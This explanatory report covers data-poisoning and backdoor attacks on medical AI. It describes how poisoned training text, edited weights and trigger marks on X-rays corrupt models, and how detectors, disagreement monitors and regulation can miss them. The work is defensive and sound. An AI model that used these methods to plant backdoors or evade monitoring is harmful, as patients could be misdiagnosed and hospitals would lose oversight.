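In January 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues published an experiment in *Nature Medicine* testing how little false text it takes to corrupt a medical language model. They implanted false medical information into a popular training dataset, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US health agency. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that harmful completions rose by 4.8% when false text made up 0.001% of the training data, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

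The attack used no secret trigger, so a tester could have exposed it by asking about the poisoned topics, but would have had to know which topics to ask about.

Alber and colleagues also built a check that picks out the medical claims in the model's answer and flags those that a biomedical knowledge graph does not support. The graph is a database that stores facts as links between terms, such as "metformin treats type 2 diabetes". The check requires only black-box access to the model and no information about the attack.

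The check caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines the detection rate $R$ with the precision $P$, which is the share of flags that are correct:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}\quad\Rightarrow\quad P=\frac{0.857\times0.919}{2\times0.919-0.857}\approx 0.80$$

About one flag in five was therefore wrong. If half of the test material was harmful, the check flagged more than a fifth of the harmless half. At that rate, a hospital chatbot that gave 1,000 harmless answers a day would set off over 200 false alarms.

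A knowledge graph covers general medicine and has no facts about individual patients. It could help catch a false claim about a drug's side effects, but not a note that wrongly lists a patient as having no penicillin allergy. If a backdoor made the model leave out a warning, there would be no false claim to check.

An attacker can also plant false facts without touching the training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) describes inserting incorrect biomedical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights. The researchers tested this with 1,025 such facts, and the model performed as well as before on other biomedical tasks. A hash would reveal such an edit only if the attacker made it after the hospital approved the model.

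### A detector for poisoned X-rays

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests a backdoor detector on a model that classifies chest X-rays for pneumonia. The simulated attacker adds a trigger to some of the training images and relabels them all as one target class. The defender has the trained model and the full training set, but doesn't know the trigger, the target class or how many images are poisoned.

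The detector combines two older methods, both of which examine the activations that the model produces for its training images. Spectral Signatures takes all the images with the same label and finds the direction $v$ in which their activations vary most. If $h_i$ is the list of activations for image $i$ and $\mu$ is the class average, the image's score is

$$s_i=\big(v^\top(h_i-\mu)\big)^2$$

Poisoned images may get high scores because the model classifies them by the trigger instead of the lungs. Activation Clustering groups the images in each class by similar activations. If a class contains a small, separate group, those images may be poisoned.

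Only the vendor could run this detector on the hospital's product, because the detector needs both the model's weights and its training images. It also doesn't check new films as they arrive. But if it found the poisoned images, an engineer could identify the mark they share and write a filter to check incoming films for it.

The X-rays in the experiment are 28 by 28 pixels. At that resolution, each pixel of a film 35 centimetres wide would cover more than a centimetre, and an ordinary left-or-right marker would shrink to a pixel or two. The hospital's films have millions of pixels, and the trigger is a small mark among many harmless ones, so results from the small images may not apply to them. Spectral Signatures also failed in most of Tajalli and colleagues' tests on customer data.

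### Eight hypothetical attacks on hospitals

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study of poisoning in health care. The researchers reviewed 41 security studies from 2019 to 2025 and used them to construct eight attack scenarios. None of the scenarios describes a real incident, and the researchers did not attack any hospital systems.

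| System | Hypothetical attack | Estimated time to detection | Researchers' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray model for pneumonia | An insider adds poisoned images to the archive | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Language model that advises doctors | An insider submits biased feedback | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Operating-room scheduler | An insider submits false feedback | 3–6 months | Medium |
| Pathology model trained across hospitals | One compromised hospital sends poisoned updates | More than a year | Medium |
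| AI note-taker | Hundreds of people pose as patients with scripted histories | More than a year, or never | Low |
| Organ allocation | An insider alters past records | 3–5 years | Low |
| Intensive-care triage in a crisis | An insider alters past records | More than a year | Low |
| Purchased medical foundation model | An attacker poisons it at the vendor | More than a year | Medium |

The detection times are expert judgements, and nobody has measured them. The most quoted figure is 6 to 12 months, but the paper gives 6 to 24 months elsewhere. Such delays are plausible because a missed cancer can take months to be discovered, but a hospital should not plan around the exact numbers.

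Abtahi and colleagues also conclude that 100 to 500 poisoned examples are enough, whatever the size of the dataset. They report success rates of 70% to 95% for medical images, but these come largely from standard collections of everyday photographs. The source listed beside the figures for vision transformers, a newer kind of image model, dates from 2018, two years before such models appeared, although a supplement lists more studies. Later results from Hu and colleagues show that implanting a more complex behaviour in a language model can take far more than 500 poisoned documents.

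#### Watching for disagreement

To detect such attacks, Abtahi and colleagues propose MEDLEY, a system that runs several models on the same case and shows where they disagree. For X-rays, it would compare the current version of a model with the previous two and with other vendors' products. It would first measure how often the models normally disagree, then look for unusual patterns, such as a sudden rise in disagreements about one group of patients. A radiologist would investigate these patterns.

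MEDLEY has not been validated, as its designers acknowledge. They have not measured its running costs, false-positive rate or the number of alerts that staff would have to handle. They suggest that expert radiologists disagree on about 3% to 5% of cases, which would be 12 to 20 films a day at the hospital. An AI and a radiologist may disagree far more often, on about 120 films a day at the rate in Woznitza and colleagues' trial.

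Looking for patterns would make those numbers manageable, but it would reveal only attacks that produce the patterns being looked for. MEDLEY might expose a backdoor that affected one ethnic group. But a backdoor triggered by a bright mark on one film a week, on patients of any age or background, would barely change the disagreement rate in any group. Without earlier versions of the vendor's product, the hospital could use only the part of MEDLEY that compares rival products.

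### What privacy law forbids and what it permits

Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy laws, mainly the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), create blind spots that attackers can exploit, because finding an attack may require comparing many patients' records. But they concede that these laws create "substantive operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers", and for the X-ray monitor this is closer to the truth.

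**HIPAA** lets a hospital use identifiable records without asking each patient when the purpose is treatment, payment or health care operations. Operations include assessing the quality of care and improving patient safety, so comparing the triage model's answers with radiologists' reports should qualify. Staff may use only as much information as the task requires. HIPAA's Security Rule also requires hospitals to record and review activity in systems that hold electronic patient data, which covers some of the logging that a backdoor investigation would rely on.

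Sharing records outside the hospital is harder. A vendor that handles patient data for the hospital must first sign a contract to protect it. For quality work with other hospitals, HIPAA allows a hospital to share a "limited data set" if the recipient signs a data-use agreement. This data set leaves out names and other direct identifiers but can keep dates, which investigators would need to reconstruct an attack. The usual method of complete de-identification reduces every date to the year.

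De-identification can also destroy evidence of a backdoor. Software that removes patients' names from X-rays may black out any writing near the edges, and with it the bright mark in the corner that triggers the backdoor. The hospital should check whether the software does this before sending X-rays to an outside laboratory.

The GDPR prohibits using health data unless an exception applies. Exceptions cover providing care and, where EU or national law allows, protecting the quality and safety of health care and medical devices. The regulation also requires appropriate security. Abtahi and colleagues mention "legitimate interests" as a legal basis for security monitoring, but a public hospital can't use that basis for its public tasks. It would have to rely on a legal duty or on the public task itself.

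They also read the GDPR as requiring consent for some automated pattern analysis. Article 22, the relevant article, restricts decisions a machine makes alone that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A monitor that passes a film to a radiologist probably makes no such decision. The objection is stronger in the fake-patient scenario, where the hospital would have to search for people whose visits looked suspicious and might mistake a sick person for an attacker.

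#### A log the hospital can keep

The triage log doesn't need its own copy of each image, because the hospital's image archive already has one. For each case, the log can store a coded case number and a hash of the image, along with the usual details of the model and the alarm. A separate, restricted table can link the codes to patients. The hospital should write down the purpose of the log, who may read it and when it will delete each entry.

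The deletion date should depend on how long a missed cancer takes to be diagnosed. If the hospital deleted its logs after six months, the minimum that the EU's AI Act will set, it could lose the record of many missed cancers before anyone diagnosed them. Six months would have been too short for nearly half of the lung cancers that both the AI and the radiologist missed in Woznitza and colleagues' trial. A hospital that wants to trace missed cancers can justify keeping its logs for at least two years if it documents that reason.

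The image archive may not hold the exact input the model received, because the product may crop a film or adjust its contrast first. The hospital should ask the vendor how to reproduce those steps for each product version.

### US rules for device makers

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally regulates software that analyses medical images as a medical device. Triage products have their own category, which is designed around a radiologist reading every image. These products must leave every case in the reading queue and work alongside normal care.

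Since 2023, Section 524B of the main US device law has set security duties for "cyber devices". These are devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. The triage product almost certainly counts. When its maker applies to sell it, the maker must provide:

- a plan to monitor, identify and address vulnerabilities after the sale, including how it will disclose them
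- processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure, with regular updates, and faster ones for critical flaws
- a list of the device's software components, including commercial and open-source ones.

The law does not mention training data or pretrained weights, so a maker could list every software library in the product and leave out the poisoned public dataset used to train it.

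FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) is non-binding guidance on how makers can meet these duties. The agency reissued it in February, mainly to replace references to its old quality rules (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR*). Several of its recommendations would also help against a tampered model: a device should install only signed updates, verify its software before running it, store security logs off the device, and notify users of anomalous behaviour.

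FDA's guidance lists algorithm changes that leave the architecture, software structure and connectivity alone among changes unlikely to affect cybersecurity. When such a change needs a new application, the maker can submit less security paperwork. Retraining an X-ray model on new films seems to fit that description, yet it is one of the easiest ways for a backdoor to get in. FDA still intends to consider any known security concerns about the device, but a backdoor may still be unknown at that point.

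FDA advises against allowing a device to return to an earlier software version unless safety absolutely requires it, because attackers can use an old version to bring back flaws that an update had fixed. A confirmed backdoor would probably meet this exception, so the maker should keep a clean earlier model that it can sign and release as an authorised downgrade. Otherwise, the device's own protections could block the rollback.

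#### The draft that names backdoors

In its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the FDA lists data poisoning among AI risks and warns that attackers could embed backdoors during training and trigger biased behaviour later. It suggests countering poisoning by validating and cleaning the data, looking for anomalies, checking hashes and training the model to resist attacks.

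The draft calls for at least two security tests from device makers: fuzz testing, which feeds malformed inputs to the software, and penetration testing, in which experts try to break in. Both could miss a backdoor triggered by a bright mark on an X-ray, because the X-ray is a well-formed file that arrives through the usual channel. The draft does not call for a scan of the model itself.

It also describes how makers could monitor a device's performance after sale, including shifts in the patients, the inputs and the way staff use the device. Most of this description concerns drift. On the 510(k) route, a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan for these devices unless the rules for that type of device call for one. For the riskiest devices, FDA may make a plan a condition of approval.

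The draft guidance was still not final in early October 2026. FDA had put it on the lower-priority list in *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, but *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency moved it to the top priorities for fiscal year 2027. The guidance would not bind device makers even if FDA finalized it.

#### Updates that FDA approves in advance

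A device maker can ask FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes, how the maker will test them and what risks they carry. Once FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application each time. FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*. National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) reports a further final version in August 2025.

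These plans let a maker correct a model that has drifted without waiting months for a decision, but they also mean that FDA does not review each retrained model. If the approved tests measure only accuracy on clean films, a backdoored update can pass them all. The maker could also plan to check the new training images and to compare the update with the previous version on films with artificial marks. A hospital choosing a product can ask whether the plan includes either step.

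FDA is still gathering views on monitoring. In September 2025, it asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which also invites comments on monitoring after sale (FDA, 2026). The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Neither document creates a duty to monitor.

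### Software that device rules don't cover

Many hospital AI tools are not medical devices under US law. The law excludes software for administrative work such as billing and scheduling, and software that only stores or displays certain health records. Many tools that turn doctor-patient conversations into notes are sold as documentation software and have not gone through FDA review. HIPAA's security duties apply to them, but Section 524B does not.

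A backdoor in a note-taking tool could omit any drug allergy when the patient mentions a particular town. The FDA would not have reviewed the tool, and the note would read normally. The hospital could detect the omission itself, either by having an independent model transcribe the visit again or by using a rule that compares each new note with the allergies already on record. False notes may also enter the training data for other models, the route Abtahi and colleagues imagine for their fake patients.

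The rules for models that hospitals build themselves are less settled. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb's proposal that Congress create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He opposes both treating them as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated. A hospital with its own model can monitor the model's activations. But Abtahi and colleagues warn that in-house teams usually have less security expertise than large vendors, and they often start from someone else's pretrained model.

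Hospital accreditation adds few binding requirements. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published voluntary guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. The guidance encourages hospitals to monitor the quality of their AI tools and to report safety events confidentially. It covers AI safety in general, but a hospital could include backdoor checks in its monitoring.

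### When someone has to report a problem

Device law requires reports mainly when a patient has come to harm or could have.

| Who reports | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US hospital | A death that a device may have caused or contributed to, to FDA and the maker; a serious injury, to the maker | 10 working days |
| US device maker | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again | 30 days, or 5 working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm |
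| EU device maker | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health; 2 days for a serious threat to public health |

A US hospital has no federal duty to report a malfunction that caused no serious injury. For example, a radiologist might find a collapsed lung on a marked film that has waited at the back of the queue for six hours, and the patient might recover fully. A voluntary report to the maker is especially valuable in such a case, because the maker may already know of similar errors at other hospitals and can't connect this one with them unless the hospital reports it.

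The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers near misses more clearly. An incident is serious if it led, or might have led, to death or a serious decline in health. A maker that is unsure whether an incident qualifies must still report it by the deadline. Makers must also collect data throughout each device's life and report a significant rise in less serious incidents if it could change the balance of risks and benefits. Whether a hospital itself must report depends partly on national law.

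Abtahi and colleagues criticise both the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act for lacking specific requirements on adversarial testing. The AI Act does cover poisoned data, but those rules won't apply to medical devices until August 2028. Until then, EU device makers have to address backdoors under the Medical Device Regulation's general requirements for safety and information security.

### What happens to an alarm at the hospital

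If the vendor monitors the triage model's activations, the alarm first appears on the vendor's computers. It helps the patient only if the product acts on it or alerts the hospital quickly. A weekly report would come too late for a patient with a collapsed lung. The alarm should therefore change the X-ray's place in the queue automatically, and the vendor should send the details to the hospital separately.

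A hospital can act on the monitor's flags without showing radiologists a warning. It can move flagged films to the front of the queue, where radiologists read them like any others. Suppose the monitor flags 1% of clean films, or four a day. If each takes three minutes to read, other patients wait at most 12 minutes longer. At a false-positive rate of 15%, the added wait could reach three hours, which is too long, so the hospital would need a monitor that flags fewer clean films.

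A pop-up warning on every flagged film would probably do harm. Four false alarms a day make nearly 1,500 a year, and most hospitals will never see a true alarm. Clinicians soon learn to dismiss such warnings by habit (alert fatigue), and the warnings then give little protection. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug-safety alerts, though some of the overrides were reasonable.

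It would be better for one trained person, such as the hospital's imaging-systems specialist, to review the week's flags together. At two minutes each, 28 flags take about an hour. This person could notice the same mark on several flagged films, which a radiologist who saw one on Tuesday and another on Friday could easily miss. The specialist also needs a named contact at the vendor and the authority to pause the product.

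Even this monitor is hard to test on small groups of patients. To show that it flags fewer than 1% of a group's clean films, the hospital needs about 300 of them without a single alarm. The hospital collects 300 films across all patients in less than a day, but if only eight a day are of children, collecting 300 of those takes more than five weeks. If the vendor updates the model every month, the hospital would have to start again before it finished.

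Looking for a pattern in the model's mistakes is slow for the same reason. Suppose radiologists find eight urgent films a day that the model failed to move forward, plus one more each week that carries the attacker's mark. After ten weeks, the hospital has 560 ordinary misses and ten marked ones. If no other films carry that exact mark, the mark is about 50 times as common among the misses as among all films. A program that compared the corners of the images could find the mark, but a person looking through the 570 films would probably take it for an ordinary marker.

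A vendor that serves many hospitals could find the pattern much sooner. If the attacker marks one film a week at each of ten hospitals, the hospitals would together have ten examples after one week. Each hospital could run the same program on its own images and send the vendor only the number of missed films with each kind of mark. The vendor would then ask for films only from hospitals with unusual counts. A small count may still need protection if it could identify a patient.
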